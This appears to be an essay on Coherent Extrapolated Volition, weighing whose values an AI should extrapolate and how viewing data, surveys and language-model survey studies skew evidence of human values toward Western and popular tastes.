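Commenters on the essay point out that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation already supplies, since it is based on what people would want if they were smarter. It might not supply kindness, and the commenters see no strong link between great science and good character. Phlebas replies that laureates can be better than average without being morally perfect. But the argument that they are better rests on an impression of what scientists are like, and the proposal leaves out the Peace Prize, the only Nobel Prize meant to reward anything like moral achievement.

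Someone looking for good character would choose a different group, and one commenter suggests the Pope and the Dalai Lama. To show why, the commenter imagines aliens who separately ask every human to name humanity's spokesman on morality and kill everyone who doesn't vote for the winner. Several people in the discussion say they would vote for the Pope because they expect others to. At least one of them would not want to live in a world built on the Pope's extrapolated wishes, so people can agree on a choice because it is obvious without thinking it is a good one.

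Laureates are also a culturally narrow group, since the science prizes mostly go to people who succeeded in Western academic institutions. One commenter expects trouble from people with such similar backgrounds and ideas and "unusually large egos", and worries that the result would be unfriendly to everyone else. Phlebas answers that including everyone protects each person only if the AI is very sensitive to individual objections, and that such an AI may never do anything. This is a fair point about small minorities, but it is much weaker when nearly all of humanity is left out.

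Choosing people by lottery would solve the practical problem better. If the AI could extrapolate each person accurately, a random sample of about 2,700 people would be enough for the precision in Yudkowsky's example, 99 percent confidence to within two percentage points. But a group of about 800,000 people, one ten-thousandth of humanity, would have no member in roughly three-quarters of such samples. CEV is supposed to take strong objections from minorities into account, so the lottery would need to be much larger or reserve places for them.

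Phlebas notes that a lottery still requires somebody to count everyone and make the winners take part, and suggests letting people apply, or mixing random people with distinguished ones. But volunteers would bring back some of the bias, because people who want an AI project to scan their brains are probably unusual.

*Troubles with CEV Part2*, another LessWrong essay, presents the choice as a trade-off between democracy and tractability. An AI is unlikely to read every brain before starting, so even a universal CEV would probably study some people closely and estimate the values of the rest. An AI that had scanned only Western minds would have to work out what Maori, Japanese or Pirahã people would want after reflection. Extrapolating only laureates avoids this difficulty, but only because it leaves out what everyone else wants.

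### The dilemma of 2010

In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a critic gave Yudkowsky a more general argument for extrapolating the values of fewer people. If the result hardly depends on whose values are included, nothing is lost by including fewer people. If adding people changes the result in a way you think is bad, you gain by leaving out those whose values are unlike yours. The critic compared including everyone to putting a dirty nappy in the wash with a shirt and then looking for a really good detergent.

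The critic didn't intend to ignore the people left out of the extrapolation. If you care about them, your extrapolated wishes will include that concern, and the AI will treat them as you would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky had already proposed that the AI filter volitions rather than people. Extrapolating one person can have several possible results, and the AI could keep some and discard others. The critic agreed that this could be done but preferred to exclude some people from the start. Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky suggested asking whether a volition would take account of the wishes of someone who would unconditionally take account of its own. A volition gains nothing by returning unconditional concern, so the test selects for real regard for others rather than willingness to bargain. A perfectly selfish volition would fail, as would one with values so rigid that nobody else's opinion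 made any difference. Yudkowsky called the test something of a hack, but Arbital later includes a similar filter as a fallback in case extrapolating everyone gives a terrible result.

This test is fairer than a list of acceptable people, because it is the same for a laureate and a religious fanatic. But it would probably let through much of what the critic feared. Someone who gave outsiders' wishes a little weight but still put his own nation first might pass. Popular-culture values would pass easily, since a person can be considerate towards everyone and still want a trivial future for them.

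The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that adding people would improve the result, which matters a great deal to anyone unsure of their own values. One of Ben-Moshe's slaveholders could use the same argument to exclude the slaves, because he would see that including them might change the result and would think the change a bad one.

A defender of the dilemma could say that if enough reflection would show the slaveholder his mistake, extrapolating slaveholders alone would correct it, and the AI would free the slaves or add them to the base. This seems right if extrapolation works perfectly, and in that case being unsure of your values gives you no reason to include anyone else. But with imperfect extrapolation, a group may keep a mistake that all its members share, and the people most likely to notice it are outside the group. That is one reason for Yudkowsky's condition that people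 should have "grown up farther together".

If extrapolation is imperfect, choosing whose values to include is a bet. Suppose you think there is a 70 percent chance that your group's result would be better than humanity's, and that excluding everyone else gains 10 units of value if you are right and loses 30 if you are wrong. The expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 9, so including everyone is the better choice even though you are probably right. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour exclusion. But the potential loss could easily be larger than the potential gain, since a narrow group's mistakes would fall mostly on people who had no part in making them.

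Phlebas also assumes that extrapolation is imperfect, since otherwise there would be no need to start with refined people. The disagreement is about whether ordinary people's values or the chosen group's blind spots would cause more errors.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because programmers who simply put their doctrine into a machine would get the technical side wrong. He then imagined much more careful programmers who still have al-Qaeda's morals but have studied the relevant science, know that they are not wise, and fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake.

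These programmers ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. One of them would tell him to study the Qur'an and follow it, but he would never do that. So they look for advice that could save him from errors he doesn't know he is making, and might save them from their own. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a better informed and more grown-up version of himself. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims.

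The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Some of your deepest values may be wrong in ways you can't see.
2. Other careful builders, whose values you reject, are in the same position and are just as confident.
3. You can't usefully tell them to adopt your values or favour your group, because they won't. Your advice has to be general enough for them to accept.
4. The best general advice is to extrapolate values instead of using present ones, and to extrapolate everyone's.
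5. Any reason you could give for exempting yourself from this advice is one that they could give too.
6. So you should follow the advice yourself and extrapolate everyone's values.

Yudkowsky takes the same approach to Dennis, a character who thinks he should own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers on how to respond to Dennis, but Yudkowsky will delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it.

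Phlebas rejects step 5. Phlebas would certainly rather have al-Qaeda's programmers extrapolate all of humanity than a group of fanatics, but asks "so what?" Phlebas argues that a person can judge al-Qaeda's group to be worse than humanity as a whole and Nobel laureates to be better. Phlebas also accuses Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because Yudkowsky had argued against the economist Robin Hanson's view that people who disagree about a fact should act as if they didn't know which of them was wrong.

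Advice does not always apply to the person who gives it. A sober person can tell a drunk not to drive and then drive home. In that case, though, a breath test can show both of them who is sober. Phlebas has no comparable test for values, and the al-Qaeda programmers would dispute that scientists are superior to clerics. Still, a judgment can be well supported even if a fanatic would claim the same support for his own. The argument is a good reason to distrust one's confidence, but it doesn't prove that every group is equally likely to be wrong.

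Step 4 is also questionable because other advice would be just as general. The al-Qaeda programmers could tell the American to hold a lottery, or to give every nation the same weight. They also accept a universal base partly because they expect the result to favor them. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so Yudkowsky imagines them asking for an extrapolation long enough for everyone else to accept Islam. The American presumably expects the believers to lose their faith. Both sides can agree on the procedure while its result is unknown, but one will be badly disappointed.

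### Only the builders

Some commenters on Phlebas's essay would go much further than laureates. A user called wedrifid does not want the AI to extrapolate psychopaths, suicidal fanatics or "jerks in general" if that could destroy everything he holds dear. Another commenter argues on selfish grounds that humanity's extrapolated wishes can never serve you better than your own, because you lose by using humanity's if the two conflict and lose nothing by using your own if they are compatible. The commenter adds that people may cooperate more if they think you are going to extrapolate everyone, so you should convince them that you are, though anyone who heard this argument would have good reason not to believe you.

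Builders who reasoned this way would extrapolate only themselves unless politics forced them to include others. One commenter says the result would be optimal for them "by definition". Phlebas disagrees, because programmers make mistakes and a group has no interests apart from those of its members. A programmer would rather have the AI extrapolate a thousand kind strangers than himself and 999 psychopaths, and his colleagues might each prefer a different thousand.

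Anyone powerful enough to stop the project can also make the selfish argument. As another commenter points out, the natural result is a base made up of you and everyone who could have stopped you. These people would be included because they are powerful, and there is no reason to expect their values to be better than average.

When Phlebas said that a builders-only plan would never get enough support, someone answered that it would need only stealth. A commenter who evidently belonged to the project replied that neither he nor a colleague would go along with it, and that the likely funders probably wouldn't pay for it. This is reassuring about those people, but other builders might go along with such a plan.

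Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He accepts that their choices will unavoidably have huge effects, but he doesn't think this entitles them to take more influence than they must. Arbital adds the case of Alice, who wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's. To get support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she must convince them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. But if they care about that, they may as well ask for their own wishes to count too.

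A commenter on the same page doubts that equal weights would prevent conflict, because they would drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are in the best position to cause trouble. The commenter argues that the obvious way to avoid conflict is to give each person enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile, which could mean giving the rich and powerful more. This objection seems to deserve a better answer than Arbital gives. The wish to avoid a fight supports including everyone who can fight, in proportion to their strength, so the case for equal weights has to rest on fairness. Arbital does also propose giving contributors a vote to accept or reject the result, but no power to rewrite it.

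### Weighting people by wisdom

A milder proposal would keep everyone in the base but give wiser people more weight. Samantha Atkins suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual or small group might have a much better goal than the majority, and that most people might want it too once they were wise enough. He replied that the extrapolation is supposed to find what people would want once they were wise enough.

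He also asked how the AI would know who is wise. He pointed out that you can't ask how you would define a made-up word like "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would need a definition first. But you can ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to that wiser self, and so on, keeping track of how far the answers have moved from the person you are now.

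Yudkowsky says programmers who wrote their own standard of wisdom into the AI would be guilty of taking over the world by proxy, since they could steer the future towards their own values without naming themselves. He also thinks it unwise to favour people who consider themselves wise. A majority of extrapolated humanity could choose to weight people by wisdom and decide how to measure it, though he strongly dislikes this idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". If even the best people were not good enough, he argues, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and if extrapolation can improve them, he sees no reason not to use it on everyone.

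Phlebas answers this charge, like the complaint about fairness, by saying that the stakes are too high for it to matter. A better defence is that the Nobel committees chose the laureates, and for other reasons, so a programmer couldn't easily fill the list with friends. But the programmers would still choose which prizes counted. If the plan became public, winning a chemistry prize would also give someone a say in humanity's future, and governments would have good reason to pressure the committees.

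The al-Qaeda programmers could do something similar by leaving the choice to established religious authorities. Yudkowsky concedes that this might work out all right, provided the AI extrapolated those authorities. If an honest attempt to extrapolate humanity failed, he would himself consider a selected base as a last resort, such as an idealised human with a push towards altruism or an imaginary civilisation of very nice people. But he would regard it as gerrymandering to try one base after another in search of a result that suited him.

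## Television, sales and clicks as evidence of what people value

Once the builders have settled whose values to extrapolate, they need evidence of what those people value. Nobody can make a complete readout of everyone's brain, which would be ideal, but records of what people watch, buy and click on already exist in huge quantities. They also cover many people who would never answer a survey. So an AI might well start from what these records show is popular.

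Inferring people's values from how they spend their time could give embarrassing results. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over watched television for an average of 2.6 hours a day in 2025, half their leisure time. They spent 35 minutes socialising and very little time reading, as the same agency reported in *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). In Britain, *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), from the media regulator Ofcom, puts viewing at 4 hours and 27 minutes a day, though this covers all video watched at home, including streaming and YouTube. The third most watched title there in 2025 was *The Celebrity Traitors*, a game show based on deception.

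### The remark about trash-talk television

When Yudkowsky wrote that CEV might "not search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show", he was worried about what television could do to the simulated people as they grew up together. He was not treating television as evidence of what real people value.

Two asides in the essay come closer to judging people by their entertainment, but in both an outsider does the judging and gets it wrong. One of the al-Qaeda programmers assumes that a careless American's AI would tile the solar system with American music videos. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky imagines someone from 1800 watching scantily clad dancers on MTV and being horrified by modern America, although Yudkowsky thinks people's morals had improved greatly since 1800.

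Companies use viewing records to infer what people want, and an AI with the same records could do so too. Economists call what people's choices suggest they want "revealed preferences", and what people say they want "stated preferences". CEV is based on what people would want after long reflection, which may differ from both.

### Time, money and what is on offer

Viewing figures measure time, and people spend time on things for many reasons. Americans spend more than four times as long watching television as socialising, but hardly anyone would conclude that they care four times as much about television as about their friends. People can watch television late at night, when they are tired and alone and their friends are often unavailable.

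The way researchers count time also affects the figures for television. For the American survey, interviewers phoned about 6,100 people once each and asked what they had done the day before. They recorded only the main activity at any given time, plus any childcare done alongside it. Adults living with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day looking after a child while mainly doing something else, including 1.9 hours during their leisure. So some of the hours counted as television probably come from parents who were also looking after their children, and who may care much more about the children than about the programme.

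People also use things they don't rate highly. Ofcom found that 60 percent of people in the UK get news from social media. But only 39 percent of those who get news from social media or video-sharing sites rate it highly for trust, compared with 65 percent of those who watch broadcast news.

Sales are also flawed evidence of what people value because they measure spending. British spending on television and streaming subscriptions rose by more than £1 billion in 2025, to £11.4 billion. Subscriber numbers had levelled off, and Ofcom attributes the increase to higher prices and bundles. Someone who inferred values from revenue would think the British had become much fonder of television. They would also give a rich household with six subscriptions six times the weight of a poor household with one, and no weight to a household with none.

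People can only choose programmes that exist, and they rarely choose ones they have never heard of. On MovieLens, a film recommendation site, most of the films that members rated were among the hundred that the site had ranked highest for them, according to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026). The ratings are therefore little evidence of how members would feel about other films.

More data does not necessarily fix this. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, argues that consumption teaches people what they like only if it varies in the right way. They learn most by trying one good at a time. For example, if a viewer only sees crime dramas with the same actor, a thousand more hours won't show whether she likes the genre or the actor. Some patterns of consumption can even strengthen people's mistaken beliefs about their own tastes.

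### Watching more than you want to

Temptation is perhaps the most serious problem, because it can lead people to watch things they would rather not watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, but the host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it.

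Kleinberg and colleagues' model splits a person into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and takes the thoughtful self's preferences as what the person really wants. Suppose someone is watching short videos. While she is interested, each video is worth *v* to her on average, and to watch it she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video there is a probability *q* that her interest continues, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. There is also a probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness", that she goes straight on to the next video whether or not she is still interested. Moreishness adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) videos that are worth nothing to her, and she still gives up *W* for each one.

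If she visits the site at all, the average length of a visit and its net value to her are:

- length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

She can foresee this, so she stays away if the net value would be negative. The table uses invented numbers, with each video worth 2, her time worth 1, and her interest lasting for ten videos.

| Chance that a video pulls her into the next | Videos per visit | Net value to her |
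|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, she watches more and gets less out of it. Her visits are longest at exactly the point where they are worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only moreishness changes. If the videos become even slightly more moreish than that, she goes from making her longest visits to deleting her account.

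Suppose instead that the site makes its videos better, so that her interest lasts for 20 of them and she never keeps watching against her will. She again watches 20 videos, but this time the visit is worth 20 to her. Both visits are the same length, so nobody can tell from that whether her evening was very good or wasted. Real content often becomes more tempting and more valuable at the same time. Longer visits are then a good sign up to a point and a bad sign after it.

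This problem can arise without greed. The site in the model is run only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats whatever people keep watching as what they want. A well-meaning AI could make the same mistake about humanity. The model is a theory, though, and it assumes that the thoughtful self is the real one. Someone who thinks idle pleasure has some value would not dismiss the extra ten videos so quickly.

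### Programmes that shape the taste for programmes

Television also differs from the lives of the people watching it. From the late 1960s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues recorded samples of American television drama and counted who appeared and what happened to them. In a typical week, well over half of the main characters committed or suffered violence, while fewer than 1 percent of Americans were victims of violent crime in a year. On screen, men outnumbered women by about three to one. Someone who knew Americans only from their television would have badly misjudged how they lived, and probably what they wanted, since people can enjoy murder mysteries without wanting real murders.

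Gerbner also believed that television changed its viewers. In surveys, heavy viewers were somewhat more likely than light viewers to overestimate their chances of encountering violence and to distrust other people. This evidence is weaker, because the two groups also differ in age, income and many other characteristics. When the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the surveys in 1980 and controlled for several of these differences at once, most of the effect disappeared.

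Even a small effect of this kind would make popularity partly circular as evidence of what people value. If a broadcaster shows little except talk shows for ten years and then finds that its audience likes them, the ten years of exposure would be part of the reason. Similarly, an AI that gave people more of whatever they watched would influence the evidence it used next.

### The case for counting what people choose

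There is still a good case for taking popularity seriously, because people give something up when they choose. Watching one programme means missing another, and a subscriber spends money that could have bought something else. People can tell a researcher that they love documentaries without giving up anything. When what people do doesn't match what they say, they may be failing to live up to their ideals, but they may also never have held those ideals very strongly.

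Data on people's choices can also help them get what they want. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared rankings tailored to each shopper with a single list of bestsellers. The tailored rankings left consumers substantially better off, although some gained much more than others. This counts against judging humanity by its bestsellers, but suggests that individual behaviour contains information about what each person wants.

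Another argument is that people who dismiss popular taste often have a different taste, which they share with others of the same education and class. Phlebas, who wanted to extrapolate Nobel laureates because ordinary tastes might be ignoble, is open to this charge. Yudkowsky worries that his picture of humanity may be too rosy, because ordinary people's "interviews don't often show up in the history books". Ratings include many of those people, and an AI that ignored ratings might be left with the opinions of people who write.

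Experts can misjudge what an audience would like. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives that researchers had designed to be more constructive. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election. The alternative feeds slightly reduced people's hostility towards the other party, by about 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ). But people also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the new feed added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. Readers may therefore like a feed slightly less even if it is better for society by the researchers' measures, and the time they spend on it is not a reliable guide to how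 much they like it or how good it is for society.

People can also approve of what they watch. Ofcom reports that seven in ten viewers of Britain's public service broadcasters are satisfied with them. So popularity is some evidence of what people value, and the problem is how to tell when it is misleading.

### Asking people as well as watching them

One way to find out is to ask people about the same things they have been choosing. *You Know What You Will Like* reports that MovieLens members' guesses about how much they would like a film predicted their later ratings better than all of the site's other information combined. Adding the guesses to that information cut the error by a quarter. But most members ignored the request for a guess. Ratings also don't show whether someone would want to be a person who liked the film, which CEV must also take into account.

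In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose these by predicting what that person would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

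The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. If people really wanted this, they should have rated the algorithm's selections much higher. They rated them only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated the political tweets among them 0.18 lower. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least on politics, engagement rose while approval fell.

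Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and happier, but no fairer, because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side as the algorithm's feed. Asking people what they want seems to remove some of the anger they dislike but not their partisanship, so it may do more to counter popular-culture values than tribal ones. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them, so a wider choice might have given a better result. A quick yes or no to a tweet is also very far from the reflection CEV requires.

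Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to make people weigh trade-offs when stating their preferences. They gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then showed them eight similar posts and gave them ten coins to divide according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The study can't show how common this gap between stated preferences and behavior is, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who didn't have it.

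The same participants later arranged a news feed for a fictional person. On average, their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random feeds did. However, people may choose more worthwhile material for somebody else than for themselves, and nobody had to give up anything real to spend the coins.

In *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), 15 people watched YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos, for ten days with a browser extension that could steer the feed towards what they said they wanted. The extension repeatedly prompted some of them about their preferences as they scrolled, and they refined those preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The others had to remember to set it themselves, and they refined their preferences an average of 0.14 times each.

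With prompts, 49.3 percent of the feed was content that people said they wanted, and it took up 58.7 percent of their viewing time. Without prompts, the figures were 20.3 and 21.0 percent. In both groups, then, what people watched roughly matched what the feed showed them. An observer who saw only their viewing would have inferred quite different values for the two groups, even though much of the difference came from the feed. The study was small, but it suggests that a little reflection can change what people watch, and that few people will reflect unprompted.

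### One hundred viewers

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A hundred people have three programmes to watch. The last column gives the number who, after careful thought, would want the programme in their lives.

| Programme | Viewers | Hours each per week | Total hours | Want it on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash-talk show | 60 | 5 | 300 | 20 |
| Detective drama | 50 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
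| Nature series | 40 | 1 | 40 | 80 |

The talk show ranks first by hours watched, followed by the drama and then the nature series. Ranking them by approval on reflection reverses the order. An AI that went by hours would give the talk show more weight than the other two combined, although at least 40 of the show's 60 viewers would rather do without it.

An average can also hide a few very heavy viewers. If ten of the talk show's viewers watch it for 20 hours a week and the other fifty watch for two, those ten people account for two-thirds of its viewing hours. They may be its greatest admirers, or they may be lonely, ill or unable to stop.

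The approval column is also somewhat suspect, since twice as many people approve of the nature series as watch it. If half of them said they approved only because it sounded respectable, discounting their answers would lower its score to 40, behind the drama but still well ahead of the talk show. Correcting for such answers can therefore change which programme comes first without moving the talk show, which did best on hours, to the top.

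CEV could still keep the talk show, because twenty people still want it and most of the others may not mind if it exists. The AI would just have less reason to build the future around it.

### Which clauses would correct the error

The "knew more" clause would correct a good deal, because people would know about all the programmes nobody had offered them and how they had felt after each of the last thousand evenings. But knowledge alone doesn't remove temptation. The guest at the party already knows that she doesn't want any more chips. "Thought faster" has the same limit, since she doesn't lack time to think.

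The clause about being more the people we wished we were covers temptation. Arbital's later version of CEV makes this explicit by giving the extrapolated people perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Someone who watches the talk show every night and wishes he could stop would get that wish. His craving also contradicts his regret, which Yudkowsky calls muddle, and a muddled wish counts for less. But a viewer who is content with the talk show has no wish to change for the clause to act on. His ideals may even come from television, and if he wishes he were like a particular celebrity, the clause will make him more like that celebrity.

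Yudkowsky thinks a whim of the moment counts for something in a person's volition, but may be outweighed if the person's future self would predictably be horrified by it. This seems right for most entertainment, which people would still enjoy on reflection, though perhaps for fewer hours.

"Had grown up farther together" is the clause most likely to carry the error forward. The simulated people need something to watch and talk about while they grow up. If they keep today's programmes and feeds, decades more of that influence will go into the result. If the builders remove them, they have to choose the replacements, and therefore the culture that forms everyone's values. The condition that people's wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" could help, because people could ask the AI to ignore tastes that advertisers or algorithms had given them. But the same media would have helped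 to form the tastes and ideals behind that request.

Requiring coherence could also favour what is popular, since very many people share a mild liking for easy entertainment. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the AI should need much wider agreement to steer humanity into one specific future than to rule one out. A future arranged around a single kind of entertainment is very specific, so a mild liking should not be enough to bring it about.

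No clause in CEV's definition can supply information that the AI never had. If it knows only that two people each watched 20 videos, modelling what they would think given more time won't reveal which of them enjoyed the evening and which wasted it. It would have to guess from its assumptions about people in general. CEV therefore calls for a model of the person's mind, and a record of their viewing is a poor substitute.

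Given such a model, people's fear of a trash-television future is useful evidence of what they value. Yudkowsky points out that people who worry about what humanity might want tend to imagine a bad result and then say "Yuck". Extrapolation is supposed to work from the part of them that reacts this way. That should protect people from a future they would hate if they could see it, but not from a trivial one that most of them would happily accept on seeing it.

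## Whose values the available data record

Besides viewing figures, an AI estimating people's values could draw on psychology, sociology and anthropology, as *Troubles with CEV Part2* expects. The essay warns that this evidence could suffer from sample bias. Even if the builders sincerely included all living humans in the extrapolation base, they could end up with one group's values, because most of the evidence came from that group and outsiders may have written much of what the AI finds about everyone else.

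Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, puts the question more generally in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). He thinks researchers who try to make AI systems do what people want tend to imagine either a single user or the whole of humanity. Most real cases fall in between. A household robot might serve two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it can't please all of them all the time. Miller asks whether the robot should follow whoever bought it, whoever uses it most or whoever it affects most.

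CEV is meant to extrapolate everybody's values. But a system that learns from existing records will in practice follow the values of the people who left them, even if its builders never chose those people.

One person replied to Miller that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone. Miller doubted it, because he thought that anyone who stepped outside their own cultural bubble might be appalled at how little people agree about what a good AI would do. Data from inside one bubble can't settle which of them is right, because the people in it may agree about things that most of humanity rejects.

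### Psychology experiments and the World Values Survey

In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues pointed out that psychologists were drawing conclusions about humans in general from a very narrow set of people. Most participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Reviews in 2017 and 2018 found little improvement. More than 90 percent of participants still came from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, with 70 percent from the United States alone. The rest of the world, about 87 percent of humanity, supplied between 5 and 8 percent.

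This matters more because people's psychology differs between societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a large body of research in which WEIRD people are psychologically unusual. They tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers, and less conformist, less respectful of authority and less loyal to their local groups.

An AI that learned about human nature from psychology journals would probably underestimate how tribal people's values are. This would be a mistake, even if someone who fears a tribal future might welcome it. The AI would give too little weight to family and community ties that most people may want to keep, and it would underestimate the hostility that the extrapolation is supposed to deal with.

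The World Values Survey covers much more of humanity. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to early 2022 and had 259 questions on subjects such as family, religion, work, politics and trust. Interviewers mostly visited people at home and used the main local language. After removing unusable data, Atari and colleagues had answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

The samples represent adults in private households, so they leave out children, prisoners, people sleeping on the street and anyone in a country the survey didn't reach. The interviews are also four to nine years old, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats outdated answers as a problem for the whole field.

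Pooling the answers without weighting them would also be a mistake. An average of about 1,450 people answered per nation, and the nations include Andorra, which has about 80,000 inhabitants. If Andorra and China each supplied 1,450 people, each Andorran would have about 17,500 times as much influence as each Chinese person. Researchers can correct this by weighting each nation's answers by its population.

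The survey also records only stated preferences. But the AI has to start from something, and a careful survey of 65 nations is a far better start than most alternatives.

### What people write

Written text is a much larger source, and most AI systems already learn from it. According to Atari and colleagues, it overrepresents WEIRD people because others are less likely to be able to read and write, to use the internet, or to put their writing where AI companies can easily get it. English also dominates language technology. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where such data come from. Most came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2 percent.

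Even people who write a lot can be hard to interpret. *Troubles with CEV Part2* gives the example of an AI extrapolating the values of three Catholics, a Muslim and two atheists, who all speak English and use the word "god". If the AI assumes they all mean the same thing by it, they will seem to agree more than they do. A commenter replied that this assumption would make some of their other statements nonsensical, so an AI with enough data on each person would notice the mistake. That seems right, but the AI would be less likely to notice it with people who have written only a few sentences.

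A retired manager of government computer systems who answered Miller suggested that an AI could work out a default set of human values from all the world's constitutions, laws and regulations, though he mentioned that the Nazis passed laws too. Miller found the idea attractive because laws and traditions that have lasted for generations have passed a kind of test. This approach would include every country but leave out a great many people within each, since rulers and legislators write the laws, and for most of history almost none of them were women or poor.

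### Early language models and survey answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting huge amounts of text. Researchers can therefore use them to test what a machine infers about people from what people have written. They give a model the questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of the people who took the survey.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public as a whole and with 60 groups within it. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each answer and measured how far those probabilities would have to shift to match the spread of people's answers. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone chose "a great deal" on a question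 with four ordered answers, a model that gave all its probability to the next answer down would score 0.67, and one that gave it all to the last answer, "not at all", would score 0.

On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, seemed to make the match worse. OpenAI's ada, which had not gone through this stage, scored 0.81 for very conservative Americans and 0.79 for very liberal ones, while text-davinci-003, which had, scored 0.66 and 0.71. These two models also differ in other ways, but Santurkar and colleagues found that the models trained with human feedback generally leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented Mormons, widowed people and people over 65 poorly. Telling a model to answer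 as a member of a group helped only a little.

Atari and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the World Values Survey questions, collected 1,000 answers to each, and measured how similar its answers were to the average answers in each nation. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 nations, the similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70. On some dimensions, though, GPT's answers were unlike those of any nation, so they can't be treated as the answers of an average American.

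They also asked GPT to list ten ways in which an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". The answers were mostly personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often describe themselves by their family ties and social roles. This result is worrying for CEV because GPT's estimate of a typical human being was skewed towards the West, and CEV would rely on that sort of estimate for anyone it had no data on.

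Tao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). According to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), answers from five GPT models resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the question brought the later models closer to that country's real answers in 71 to 81 percent of cases, but did not remove the Western lean.

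### Results from 2026

Newer models are far more capable but still have much of this bias. When researchers ask them to answer as a "typical person", their answers resemble those from Catholic European countries, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026).

Models can match people's survey answers more closely when asked to predict those answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of country and language, and measured the distance between each model's answers and people's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, putting the question in the local language made almost no difference. Telling it where the user came from reduced the distance only from 0.343 to 0.336, but asking it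 to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced the distance to 0.270, about a fifth lower.

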